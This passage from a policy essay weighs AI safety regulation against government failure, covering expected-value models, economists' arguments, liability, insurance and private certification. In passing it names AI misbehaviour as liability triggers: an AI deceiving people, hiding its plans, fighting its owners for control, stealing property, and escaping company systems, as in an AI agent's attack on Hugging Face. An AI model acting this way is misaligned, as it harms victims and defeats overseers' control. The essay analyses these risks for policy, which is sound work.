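The officials in these events had no AI safety law to abuse. They used a 2018 export law that Congress had passed for other purposes, and rejecting every AI safety bill would leave that law in place. The proposal for drug-style approval had also failed a few weeks earlier, partly because people who distrusted licensing resisted it, and its failure did not protect Anthropic. This is a problem for sceptics who read the events as proof that officials will abuse any power over AI and should not get more of it.

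The episode therefore supports some of Maxwell Tabarrok's premises but counts against his conclusion. The government did want the technology for itself and restricted other people's access to it. But it became involved because a model had military value, and it would probably have done so with or without safety laws. Keeping the state out of frontier AI no longer seems possible, so the practical question is which limits will apply to its involvement.

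Congress could respond by narrowing the export law and adding nothing else. This would prevent a repeat of the June order and suit someone who thinks AI poses little danger, but it would also leave the government without a clear way to stop a dangerous release. Just Security points out that unless the government considers broader safety rules, private one-off directives may be the Commerce Department's only tool.

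The alternative is a narrow statute that allows the government to block a model under strict conditions. Anthropic asked for something like this in its statement on the order, which said government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a transparent and fair legal process. Ball and Londoño want a law as well, though neither wants drug-style approval. To meet the objections in this episode, the statute would need several limits:

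- It would name the dangers that justify blocking a model, such as help with attacks on essential services, and exclude political content.
- It would apply the same test to every developer, so that officials could not ban one model and ignore an equally capable rival.
- Officials would have to give written reasons, with secret evidence going to a judge instead of the public.
- An order would end after a short period, perhaps two weeks, unless a court extended it.
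- The government could not use export controls or similar powers to get round these limits when a company released a model at home.

The last limit matters because a statute that created a fair procedure but left the older powers alone would let officials use whichever tool had the fewest conditions. The law would then add to their discretion, as public choice economists would expect.

Under such a statute, the government would have had to describe the jailbreak in its June letter and explain why Fable was more dangerous than models already on sale. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government would probably have lost in court. If officials knew of something worse, they could have shown it to a judge and kept the models off the market for longer.

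Written limits still have to be enforced, and American judges often defer to the president on national security. An administration determined to punish a company could also use contracts, investigations or immigration rules. Ball's 2024 warning applies too, because a later legislature could widen the list of dangers under pressure from unions or other groups. But a statute would give companies rights they could enforce, while Executive Order 14409 explicitly gives them none.

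A single dispute between one administration and a company it disliked is also weak evidence about governments in general. A different administration might have used the export law more fairly, or not at all. Congress cannot know who will hold the power next, which is a reason to write the limits into law.

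## Weighing regulatory failure against catastrophic risk

Even a law with all those limits might fail. Whether Congress should pass it anyway depends on how bad a disaster it might prevent, and on the chance that it would make one more likely. Economists usually make such choices by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results. Several prominent sceptics of AI regulation don't quantify the danger, so their readers cannot tell whether regulating would do more expected harm than leaving AI alone. Economists who do quantify it tend to leave out the possibility that government makes it worse.

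### The terms of the comparison

The net benefit of a safety rule is

net benefit = [(1 − q)a − qb]L − C

Here q is the probability that the rule backfires. The rule lowers the probability of a catastrophe by a if it works and raises it by b if it backfires. L is the loss from a catastrophe, and C is the cost of the rule, including any benefits of AI that it delays.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a and b are both 0.2 percentage points, a catastrophe would cost 100 years of output, and the rule costs 5 per cent of one year's output. If the chance of backfire is 0.3, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.08 percentage points on average. That is worth 8 per cent of a year's output, so the net gain is 3 per cent. If the chance of backfire is 0.4, there is a net loss of 1 per cent. The rule breaks even at 0.375. The table also shows the result when the catastrophe is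 ten times worse.

| Chance of backfire | Net benefit if L is 100 years of output | Net benefit if L is 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +3% of a year's output | +75% |
| 0.4 | −1% | +35% |
| 0.5 | −5% | −5% |
| 0.6 | −9% | −45% |

With the larger loss, the break-even probability rises to about 0.49, but no loss is large enough to raise it to 0.5. At 0.5, the rule is as likely to increase the risk as to reduce it, and a bigger catastrophe magnifies both effects equally. A large enough potential loss can therefore justify a rule despite an ordinary cost, but only if the rule is more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it.

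The limit is one half only because a and b are equal. In general, the rule breaks even when q is (a − C/L)/(a + b), which approaches a/(a + b) as the loss grows. The limit is two-thirds if a backfire would raise the risk by half as much as success would lower it, and one-third if it would raise the risk by twice as much.

Most of the failures that public choice economists describe waste money without increasing the danger, as when an agency collects documents nobody reads. To allow for this, let p be the chance that the rule works. The bracket then becomes pa − qb, and the remaining probability is the chance that the rule does nothing. Take the earlier illustration in which 70 of 100 safety rules failed, and suppose that 60 of them did nothing and 10 backfired. With the other numbers unchanged, such a rule loses 1 per cent of a year's output if a catastrophe costs 100 years of output, but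 gains 35 per cent if it costs 1,000. A rule that will probably fail can therefore be worth having if the danger is very large and most failures only waste money. To argue against such a rule, a sceptic has to show that regulators often make things worse, as well as that they usually disappoint.

The cost of a rule varies just as widely. Suppose ten frontier developers each spend $10 million a year to comply with a disclosure law, a total of $100 million in an economy that produces about $31 trillion. Suppose also that the law is meant to prevent a disaster that would kill one American in a hundred. If each life is valued at 100 years of output per person, the disaster would cost one year's output, and the law would pay for itself if it cut the disaster's probability by one in 310,000. Compliance costs are therefore a weak objection to disclosure. A better objection is that the law might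 backfire or, as Ball feared, grow into heavier regulation.

Delay causes a far larger loss. In the earlier example, advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's deaths, so each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths, or roughly 0.075 per cent of the world's population. If each life is valued at 100 years of output per person, that loss equals 7.5 per cent of a year's world output. This alone would offset almost all of the 8 per cent that the invented rule saves when q is 0.3. Valuing each life more highly would not change the result, because it raises the losses from delay and from catastrophe by the same proportion. Counting future generations would change it, because they lose far more from extinction than from a year's delay.

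### Cowen's agnosticism

Like Cochrane's, Tyler Cowen's case against slowing AI starts from ignorance of the future, but Cowen applies it directly to human extinction. *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen 2023) argues that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels knew what changes they would bring, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" because he considers every specific scenario unlikely. He also thinks that people who keep reasoning about the far future will talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how a society might be destroyed than how it holds together.

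The post calls extinction by AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future" that people try to imagine. It gives no probability and no estimate of the loss. Cowen takes the danger seriously enough that his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, has funded work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

The rest of the post is about what would be lost by holding back. Cowen expects immense benefits from AI, including help with other existential risks. He argues that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so refusing AI would not preserve it. He sees no realistic prospect of international cooperation and no case for waiting while China takes the lead. In the formula, C is large, and b may be too if Chinese developers would be more dangerous. Regulators' motives, which are central to public choice, play almost no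 part in his argument.

Cowen is agnostic about AI's harms but fairly confident about its benefits, and that confidence is hard to reconcile with radical agnosticism. If nobody can foresee even the medium-term results of AI, nobody can know that the good will "considerably outweigh the bad", as he says he believes, or that a Chinese lead would turn out worse than an American one.

Cowen's other remarks on the risk also use words rather than numbers. According to the summary of the EconTalk podcast interview *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he thinks people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state over a risk that is "far from certain". The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as saying he has never been convinced that AI will destroy the world. But a danger can justify a rule without being certain or even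 probable. In the invented example, the rule changes the probability of catastrophe by at most a fifth of a percentage point.

In October 2026 Cowen defended light regulation with an argument that does rest on government failure. EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) reports a post in which he argued that much of the American economy eventually becomes overregulated, so AI can stay lightly regulated for now. Overregulation, he wrote, "will have decades, maybe centuries, to catch up". He offered no data. The argument is reasonable for harms that build up slowly, because a late rule can still deal with most of them. But it depends on no catastrophe happening during those decades, which is the point in dispute.

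### The "safe uncertainty fallacy"

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* replied to Cowen's 2023 post. The fallacy is to argue that a situation will turn out fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander could not tell which better argument Cowen might have in mind, so he answered three possible ones.

The first argument for a low estimate is that very few things have ever threatened to kill everybody, so without strong evidence the estimate should stay near zero. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth, and says nobody would find it reassuring that they didn't know what to expect. He adds that the estimate depends on which earlier cases one counts. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed humanity, which suggests a risk of about zero. But by his account,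 each time a more intelligent human species appeared, it wiped out its predecessor, which suggests about 100 per cent.

The second argument is that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes, so its probability must be small. Alexander replies that anyone can make a probability as small as they like this way by listing more alternatives. The starship's crew might be traders, missionaries or scientists, but listing these possibilities does not make the ship safer. The third argument is that people should treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it. He compares this with doctors who said in early 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people, before anyone had studied the question.

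Alexander estimated the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent and asked for Cowen's estimate. He pointed out that "distant possibility" could mean 33 per cent, 5 per cent or 1 per cent. This is his most useful objection, because the right policy depends heavily on the probability.

The rule he proposes has a weakness similar to the one he attacks. He says that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. But somebody who knew nothing about AI could not give 50 per cent each to extinction, a golden age and very little change, because the total would be 150 per cent. Ignorance alone does not justify any particular probability, high or low. Both of his historical comparisons are also loose, since most inventions could not act on their own, and no earlier human species designed the one that replaced it. In his account of the pause debate he gave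 a lower figure, about 20 per cent. Such numbers are rough judgments, but stating one lets other people work out its implications.

Alexander did not estimate the chance that regulation would backfire. He ended the post with a joke that American society, designed to strangle innovation, had at last met a problem that "overactive regulators" could solve. The joke treats regulatory failure as a benefit, assuming that regulators err only towards delay.

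Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that Cowen has more recently been challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias answers that the investment advice he has had from safety advocates was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and that it paid off.

That advice is consistent with fearing AI. Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful and perhaps fatal should expect chip makers to do well first, and nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Share prices are therefore weak evidence about the risk of extinction. They are better evidence about smaller disasters, because insurers and investors would survive a wave of cyberattacks but lose money in it.

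### Broughel and Pascal's mugging

In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gives a fuller argument about how to weigh the risk. He proposes that policymakers first ask whether human-level AI is feasible, then whether its risks are existential, moderate or benign, and then whether any policy could reduce them at an acceptable cost. He adapted these questions from the 1990s debate over the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. He calls the likelihood of a "Terminator scenario" unclear and gives no number for it.

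Broughel thinks ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails for existential risks, because even a small chance of saving humanity can seem to justify almost any cost. He calls this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers to return tomorrow with an enormous reward if the victim hands over his wallet today. However improbable the victim finds this, the mugger can name a reward large enough to give handing over the wallet a positive expected value. To avoid being bankrupted by "phantom risks", Broughel would set cost-benefit analysis aside and require advocates of a rule to show empirically that the problem exists and that their solution would work.

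The comparison to Pascal's mugging fails if the probability of disaster is not tiny. *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* points out that advocates generally do not ask anybody to ignore how improbable a disaster is. Wiblin (2012) compares reducing existential risk with voting, which many people consider sensible even though a single vote hardly ever decides an election.

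The mugging also depends on an unlimited reward. If the loss is 100 years of output, the hypothetical rule has to cut the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.05 percentage points to cover its cost, even if it cannot backfire. The calculation therefore does not justify spending on every remote danger. Broughel's worry becomes serious when L includes the trillions of people who might live in the future. The rule's cost then hardly matters, but the harm from a backfire would also be enormous. The case for the rule then depends mainly on whether it is more likely to help or to harm, so Broughel is right to demand evidence that the solution would work.

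Broughel's demand for proof of the problem is harder to meet, because nobody can observe extinction and then regulate. He generally prefers to wait and see, but concedes that this "may not work for existential risks", although he presumes there will be early signs. He also accepts very strict rules for harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, such as software that would probably make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. Requiring harms to be "fairly likely" is demanding, because an unlikely harm can still carry a large expected loss. A 1 per cent chance of losing 100 years of output is an expected loss of one year's output.

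Broughel also suggests that a pause or ban might increase existential risk by holding back careful developers while rogue states and criminals continued. He says the risks of the two approaches "must be weighed against one another", but does not estimate either. Part of his example supports a pause or ban, because he includes groups that would steal advanced AI, and they can steal only what somebody has built.

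Broughel counts cases rather than weighing regulatory failure against catastrophic risk. He lists eight combinations of answers to his three questions and compares prevention, which relies on regulation, with resilience, which relies on markets and growing wealth. He finds resilience clearly better in four cases and prevention in none, so he concludes that resilience should be the default. But in two of those four cases the danger does not exist, and in the other two no policy can reduce it, so any rule would look useless. In the remaining four his answer is "prevention or resilience", even when the risk is existential and the solution is cheap. Counting this way treats every combination as equally likely and equally important. Someone who gave a 5 per cent chance to the case with an existential risk and a cheap solution would have good reason to act on it, however many harmless cases were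 on the list.

### Sceptics who rank the danger or grant it

Cochrane ranks the danger from AI, probably below war, a deadly pandemic and civil unrest, but doesn't quantify it. Even if he is right, a rule aimed at the fourth-largest danger can be worth more than one aimed at the largest if it costs less or is more likely to work. He also treats the threats as separate, although advocates of AI safety rules fear that AI will help cause a pandemic.

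Maxwell Tabarrok accepts that AI companies may be putting the world at risk, so his argument does not depend on the danger being small. He disputes the sign of the bracket. If governments speed up the most dangerous uses of AI, then q or b is large, and a bigger catastrophe makes regulation look worse. His argument has the right form for a debate about extinction, but he needs evidence that safety laws, rather than AI's military value, draw governments in. The events of 2026 suggest that military value was enough to draw them in.

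Robin Hanson, another George Mason economist, debated the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would take over the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely. His objection is about the probability of one kind of catastrophe and draws little on public choice. He has also proposed making developers liable for that kind of disaster, which would leave insurers to price much of the risk.

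Some writers say their case depends on the risk. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, in a 2026 column reposted as Instapundit's *JAMES PETHOKOUKIS*, says governments can treat AI companies much like other firms "if you think super-advanced AI isn't on the horizon". He adds that five out of six AI technologists in one survey hold that view. He still wants targeted rules for some security problems, such as those involving AI models used in government systems.

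One technologist in six in his survey does expect such AI. Someone who gave every technologist's view equal weight, and who thought super-advanced AI had a 6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, would put the overall risk at 1 per cent. That is far too high to ignore if the catastrophe would destroy 100 years of output. Safety rules are mainly for outcomes less likely than the one the majority forecasts.

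Dean Ball expresses similar scepticism more strongly. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he says he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", as well as pauses and bans, and is sceptical of existential risk because he cannot prove a negative. He allows one exception to his opposition.

AI could also cause catastrophes short of extinction. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith is not very afraid that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity, but he describes a different danger that does scare him. He also wants action on AI as a security threat. A low estimate of the probability of extinction is therefore not enough to reject safety rules, because a smaller disaster may be much more probable. On the valuation used above, an attack that killed one person in a thousand would cost a tenth of a year's output. Cutting its probability by 5 percentage points would be worth half a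 per cent of a year's output, about $155 billion for the United States.

### Jones's estimate of what prevention is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, has put numbers on most of the terms that the sceptics do not quantify. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value American agencies use when writing safety rules, about $10 million per life. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. If the risk arrives within 10 to 20 years, spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year could be justified, before allowing for how well the spending works.

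Jones compares this with Covid-19. The American economy lost nearly 4 per cent of output as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. He does not claim that this was the right amount. People could lower their own risk of infection by staying at home, but nobody can lower their own risk of extinction that way, which makes the case for public action stronger than it was for Covid-19.

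In the model, a person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk that would kill everyone. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the probability of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. As a cautious first guess, Jones takes an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1 per cent and a life worth 180 years of consumption. The product is 0.018, so the best share of output to spend is about 1.8 per cent.

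The fuller version describes how spending x reduces the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk without any spending is δ₀, the fraction of it that spending could ever remove is φ, and the effectiveness of the spending is α. In the baseline, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. Jones values the life at stake at about 120 years of consumption, after discounting and allowing for people being ten years older. This is close to the 100 years of output in the invented example. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of output a year, which reduces the risk to 0.67 per cent. The table shows how this result changes when one assumption changes.

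| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people count as much as one further generation | 29.5% |

Because so much is uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values for the main assumptions, such as a risk of anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the runs. In 33.1 per cent of the runs it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose for his assumptions, so they are not the odds that spending is worthwhile.

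In a survey Jones cites, more than 2,500 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 or 10 per cent for existential risk, depending on the question. His 1 per cent is well below both figures, though skill at building AI does not make the researchers good at forecasting extinction.

Two of these results bear directly on the sceptics' arguments. First, the optimal spending in a standard cost-benefit calculation can be zero, as it is when the risk is 0.1 per cent. Jones gets his large numbers without placing any value on future generations, so they do not depend on the astronomical stakes behind Pascal's mugging. Second, risks of 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent lead to opposite policies, though Cowen's phrase "a distant possibility" could describe either.

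### Whether Jones allows for government failure

Jones's model allows for wasteful spending. The effectiveness of spending can be as low as zero, which represents an agency that achieves nothing. If spending were five times less effective than in the baseline, as it would be if officials wasted four of every five dollars, the best amount to spend would be zero. Wolf's argument that public bodies have higher costs than necessary therefore fits into the model, and severe waste is enough to overturn its main result. But spending can never raise the risk, so the model has no counterpart to q or b.

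Jones's model can easily be extended to include the chance that spending backfires. In his baseline, the first dollar of spending brings benefits worth about three dollars using his approximation, or about four using the exact formula. If spending had a chance q of raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it, the expected benefit of that dollar would be multiplied by 1 − 2q. The best amount to spend would then fall to zero once q passed a threshold between 33 and 38 per cent, depending on which estimate is used. Counting one future generation would raise the threshold to about 45 per cent. Jones's case for spending therefore holds if the chance of backfire is moderate, but not if government is as likely to do harm as good.

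He also estimates the value of reducing the risk, but not which policy would reduce it. He calls the outcome without intervention almost certainly inefficient, because AI companies impose large costs on others. He ends by asking whether governments should tax advanced chips to pay for safety research. In a January 2026 interview reported by Gilson (2026), he suggested the same tax, along with international controls like those on nuclear weapons, but didn't describe either fully. He said the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and at least 1 per cent of American output, or more than $310 billion a year.

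By Tullock's logic, researchers, contractors and AI companies would compete hard for a budget of that size. Some of the money might go to work that is labeled safety research but makes AI more capable, which could raise the risk. An economist who accepted Jones's estimate of the danger could still reject a $310 billion public fund, or prefer to start with a much smaller one and expand it if the research proved useful.

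The model also leaves out the cost of delay. Jones assumes that AI will be developed, so the only cost of reducing risk is the consumption that people give up. In an earlier paper, he asked how much risk people should accept for faster growth, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced deaths from other causes. His estimate therefore supports spending on research and testing more than it supports a long pause.

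Acemoglu and Lensman do count the benefits society gives up by waiting, but their model assumes a well-meaning government, so it too leaves out the ways politics can distort regulation.

### What advocates of regulation should estimate

Advocates of safety rules should also estimate the chance that their own proposals would make a catastrophe more likely. They usually say more about the probability and size of the catastrophe itself. For example, Winter and Bullock's calculation in favour of preparing to regulate leaves out the chance of doing harm.

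The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, blames the race towards more powerful AI on the self-interest of many people, companies and countries, and says there are no institutions able to control the greatest risks. His account of the private side resembles public choice reasoning. A complete argument also has to include the interests of the officials who would run such institutions.

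Some advocates of AI regulation have considered how it could fail. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interviewer raises the standard objections to strict controls, that innovation stagnates and politically connected firms gain power, and finds that the AI safety researcher David Krueger had considered many of them. The forum post about an agency that favours defence contractors over a small safety team also came from the AI safety community, as a warning about the community's own proposals. Laufer and colleagues worked out conditions under which a weak standard makes a product less safe. These sources identify ways a rule could backfire, which legislators can check a bill against, though none of them provides a value for q.

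Past cases give only a rough idea of how often safety regulation backfires. Of those discussed earlier, nuclear power is the clearest example of backfire and aviation the clearest counterexample. These cases show that regulation can backfire but does not always do so. However, they were chosen because they are famous, so counting them would not give a reliable rate.

A more promising approach is to estimate q for a particular rule from the way it might go wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without an American pause on training more powerful models, American developers would create a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that the same work would be three times as dangerous abroad. If a fraction m of the work moved, the risk from it would be 3m per cent, so the pause would reduce the risk only if less than a third of the work moved. That is a demanding threshold for supporters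 of the pause, but opponents would have to show that more than a third would move. Both could study where the advanced chips are, how many engineers would emigrate and whether other governments would join. If the work were only 1.5 times as dangerous abroad, the pause would reduce the risk as long as less than two-thirds of it moved.

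## Liability, insurance and private auditors as alternatives to a regulator

Someone who expects a government agency to do harm can still want AI developers to take more care. Writers who share the public choice view of officials have proposed making developers pay for the damage they cause, requiring them to carry insurance, and having competing private bodies check their work. Courts or officials must still enforce these arrangements, but officials have fewer decisions to make and so fewer chances to make mistakes.

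### Liability and the limits of a company's assets

Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a company must compensate people it injures by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability requires it to compensate them even if it was careful. This would solve the problem in the hospital example without a testing law. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would run the test, because doing so would save it more than the test cost.

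Under liability, the developer chooses its own precautions and usually knows most about its model, so no official has to know which test is best. Developers also have no permit to lobby for. Ball accepts in his 2025 framework that judge-made law can adjust to harms as they appear, an approach he often prefers to passing laws against hypothetical harms.

Liability deters too little when the harm is greater than everything the company owns. A developer worth $100 billion that causes a $10 trillion loss will bear at most 1 per cent of it. Suppose a precaution would lower the probability of such a loss by 0.1 percentage points. That is worth $10 billion to society but at most $100 million to the developer, which will not spend more than that. A developer worth $1 billion would spend at most $1 million. Liability therefore has the weakest effect on companies with the least to lose, and a large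 company might move its riskiest work into a small subsidiary. Liability also could not be enforced after a disaster that killed everyone.

Ball also has practical objections. Only about half of the money that American defendants pay in injury cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Most cases end in a settlement or dismissal, so they do little to clarify the law. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it was to blame.

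Ball's main objection concerns misuse by customers. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its network, and Ball thinks AI will become an equally basic technology. But he points out that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, so the comparison does not support protection without regulation. A developer can also train its model to refuse dangerous requests, whereas a power company cannot limit its electricity to lawful uses.

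### Hanson's "foom liability"

Liability might still reduce the risk of a catastrophe if courts awarded higher damages for smaller incidents that resemble one. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a legal scholar, says that a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt with most of the damage unpaid, and that no plausible insurance policy would cover it. He proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. A commentary from LawAI, where Winter and Bullock work, recommends them when a small incident could easily have become a catastrophe that nobody could pay for.

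For example, suppose an AI system does $100 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. If the court adds $10 billion to the damages, a developer worth $100 billion can pay, and it has reason to prevent the next such incident. But the court has to estimate the 1 in 1,000 probability, which is difficult.

Robin Hanson's *Foom Liability* proposes a formula that avoids this estimate. "Foom" is a nickname for the runaway self-improvement that he and Yudkowsky debated. Hanson wanted a policy that would help a lot if this risk is high and cost little if it is low, so that people could adopt it without first agreeing about the risk. He expects many near misses for every such disaster, as when an AI tries to hide its plans and fails.

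He would make the owners strictly liable, as the law already does for people who use dynamite or keep tigers, because nobody yet knows what proper care would be. They would owe

D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount added to it, and F is a multiplier greater than 1. N is the number of the following conditions that helped to cause the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
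- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole other people's property.

Hanson does not set values for M and F. With M at $10 million and F at 3, the owners would owe $15 million for an incident that did $5 million of harm if none of the eight conditions applied, about $1.2 billion if four did, and about $98 billion if all eight did.

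A near miss in this scheme is a real injury that falls short of a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as one, since the AI agent behind it could do many kinds of tasks.

The legislature would choose M and F once, and courts would only have to count conditions, so officials would have little discretion. But the lawsuits could be very expensive, and Tullock would have counted the spending on them as waste. In the example, a fifth condition would raise the amount owed from $1.2 billion to $3.6 billion, so both sides would spend heavily to argue about whether the monitoring was negligent or the AI's values had changed greatly.

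A developer could also lower its bill by preventing the small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Some disasters may have no near misses. For example, a model that helps somebody design a pathogen might do no visible harm before the first outbreak. Hanson quotes Yudkowsky, who fears this scenario far more than he does, as saying that the scheme might help if every country enforced it.

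### Whether insurers could price the risk

Hanson would also require insurance, so that companies could not escape large damages by going bankrupt. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on American liability law, likewise recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, along with punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure.

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has good reason to study them and to charge careless customers more. It does some of a regulator's work but, unlike a regulator, loses its own money when it misjudges a risk. This approach succeeded with steam boilers, which often exploded in the nineteenth century. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured and refused to cover unsafe ones.

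Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from, as they had with boiler explosions. They have often withdrawn from risks of this kind. In the 1950s they would cover only $60 million of damage from a nuclear plant, so Congress added government cover in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and limited what the industry would have to pay. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, until the government agreed to share the losses. Since January 2026, standard American policy wording has included optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

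A reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, also titled *foom liability*, suggests requiring the most ambitious developers to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. In its most hopeful scenario, insurers at first ask the most reputable companies for more than $10 billion, then sell one policy for $5 billion after a year and several for $3 billion six months later. The post gives this scenario, whose prices are hypothetical, a 10 per cent chance. It gives a 55 per cent chance to one in which companies avoid the requirement because the law cannot reliably distinguish dangerous software from safe.

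A real insurance price would be useful to both sides of the debate. An insurer that charged $3 billion for a year's cover against $100 billion of damage would have to believe that the chance of a total loss was below about 3 per cent. Such a price would also be the kind of prediction Cowen wants from people who worry about AI.

A policy with $100 billion of cover would pay for only 1 per cent of a $10 trillion loss. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital between them. The premium would reflect the likelihood of a disaster, but not any damage above the policy's limit. The LessWrong post's rough guess is that liability would provide a tenth of the ideal incentive. The post still supports the scheme, mainly because developers that are too confident about safety would respond to the price of medium-sized accidents.

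### Combining tests with liability

In a 2023 working paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles modelled developers whose algorithms may have very uncertain effects on outsiders. Neither compulsory approval nor compulsory testing produced the best result for society in their model. If tests were cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability came close, even if developers had limited liability and could not pay for all the harm.

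An invented example shows how liability and compulsory testing can work together. A developer worth $1 billion expects to earn $100 million from a new model. There is a 1 per cent chance that the model would cause a disaster costing far more than the developer owns, and a $20 million test would reveal whether it would. With liability alone, the developer skips the test because it costs more than the $10 million the developer would lose on average from a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 billion. With a compulsory test alone, the developer has no financial reason to hold back a model that fails. With both, the developer knows that releasing a failed model would mean losing $1 billion to earn $100 million, so it keeps the model off the market.

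No official has to approve the release, so there is no permit for companies to lobby for. But the example assumes a test that is cheap and accurate, and Carpenter and Ezell found few established signs of catastrophic risk for a test to measure. Somebody also has to make sure developers test honestly.

### Ball's framework for private governance

Ball would give that job to private bodies. His framework works as follows:

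1. A legislature sets up a government commission to license private organisations that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Developers choose whether to take part. A private body certifies those that meet its safety and security standards, and audits them once a year.
3. A certified developer gets protection from tort lawsuits, meaning claims for injury or damaged property, over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
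4. The private body can withdraw this protection from a developer that breaks its rules. The protection never covers reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct.
5. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke the licence of one that behaves negligently, for example by ignoring violations. Every developer that it certified then loses its protection.

Several parts of the design respond to Wolf's theory. Unlike a government agency, these bodies would compete on cost and method, and could lose their licences. The commission would have no general power to make rules, and could consider only how well a body prevents injury and loss of property. These limits are meant to prevent the gradual expansion that Ball feared from SB 1047's Frontier Model Division. Taking protection away from all of a body's clients at once gives careful developers a reason to avoid lenient bodies.

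Ball took much of this from the idea of regulatory markets, which Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They would require every company in a regulated field to choose a licensed private regulator, though it could switch later. Ball would let a developer decline to join and remain subject to ordinary liability. He presents this choice as a market test of whether private regulation or ordinary liability works better.

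That test would measure the wrong thing, because developers would choose the system that costs them least, while much of the harm falls on people who have no say in the choice. In the hospital example, neither the hospitals nor their patients are customers of the private body. Ball suggests that lawmakers could later judge the bodies by results, such as the number of harmful incidents involving the firms they certify. This would work for frequent harms, but a body could be lax about rare catastrophes for years before its results looked worse.

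The protection from lawsuits would cover the hospital example, because a criminal misuses the model there. A certified developer would therefore have even less financial reason to run the $10 million test, and the decision would depend on whether its private body required the test. The developer would remain liable for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, because Ball keeps liability for models that escape from a company's own systems. He also describes a weaker version of the framework, in which full protection applies only to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in damage. This version is better for advocates of safety rules, because it leaves developers liable for the disasters those advocates fear most.

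*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) combines regulatory markets with a national register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government confidentially how they trained and tested each model and what they knew about its dangers. Business customers would have to check that a model was on the register, so the government could stop its use by suspending the registration.

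The register would give officials information they now lack, without requiring them to set any standards. But their power to suspend would be much like the power the Trump administration used against Anthropic in June 2026, and through confidential disclosure the state would learn about useful military abilities before anyone else. The register would therefore also need the limits proposed for a blocking statute, such as written reasons and a quick court hearing.

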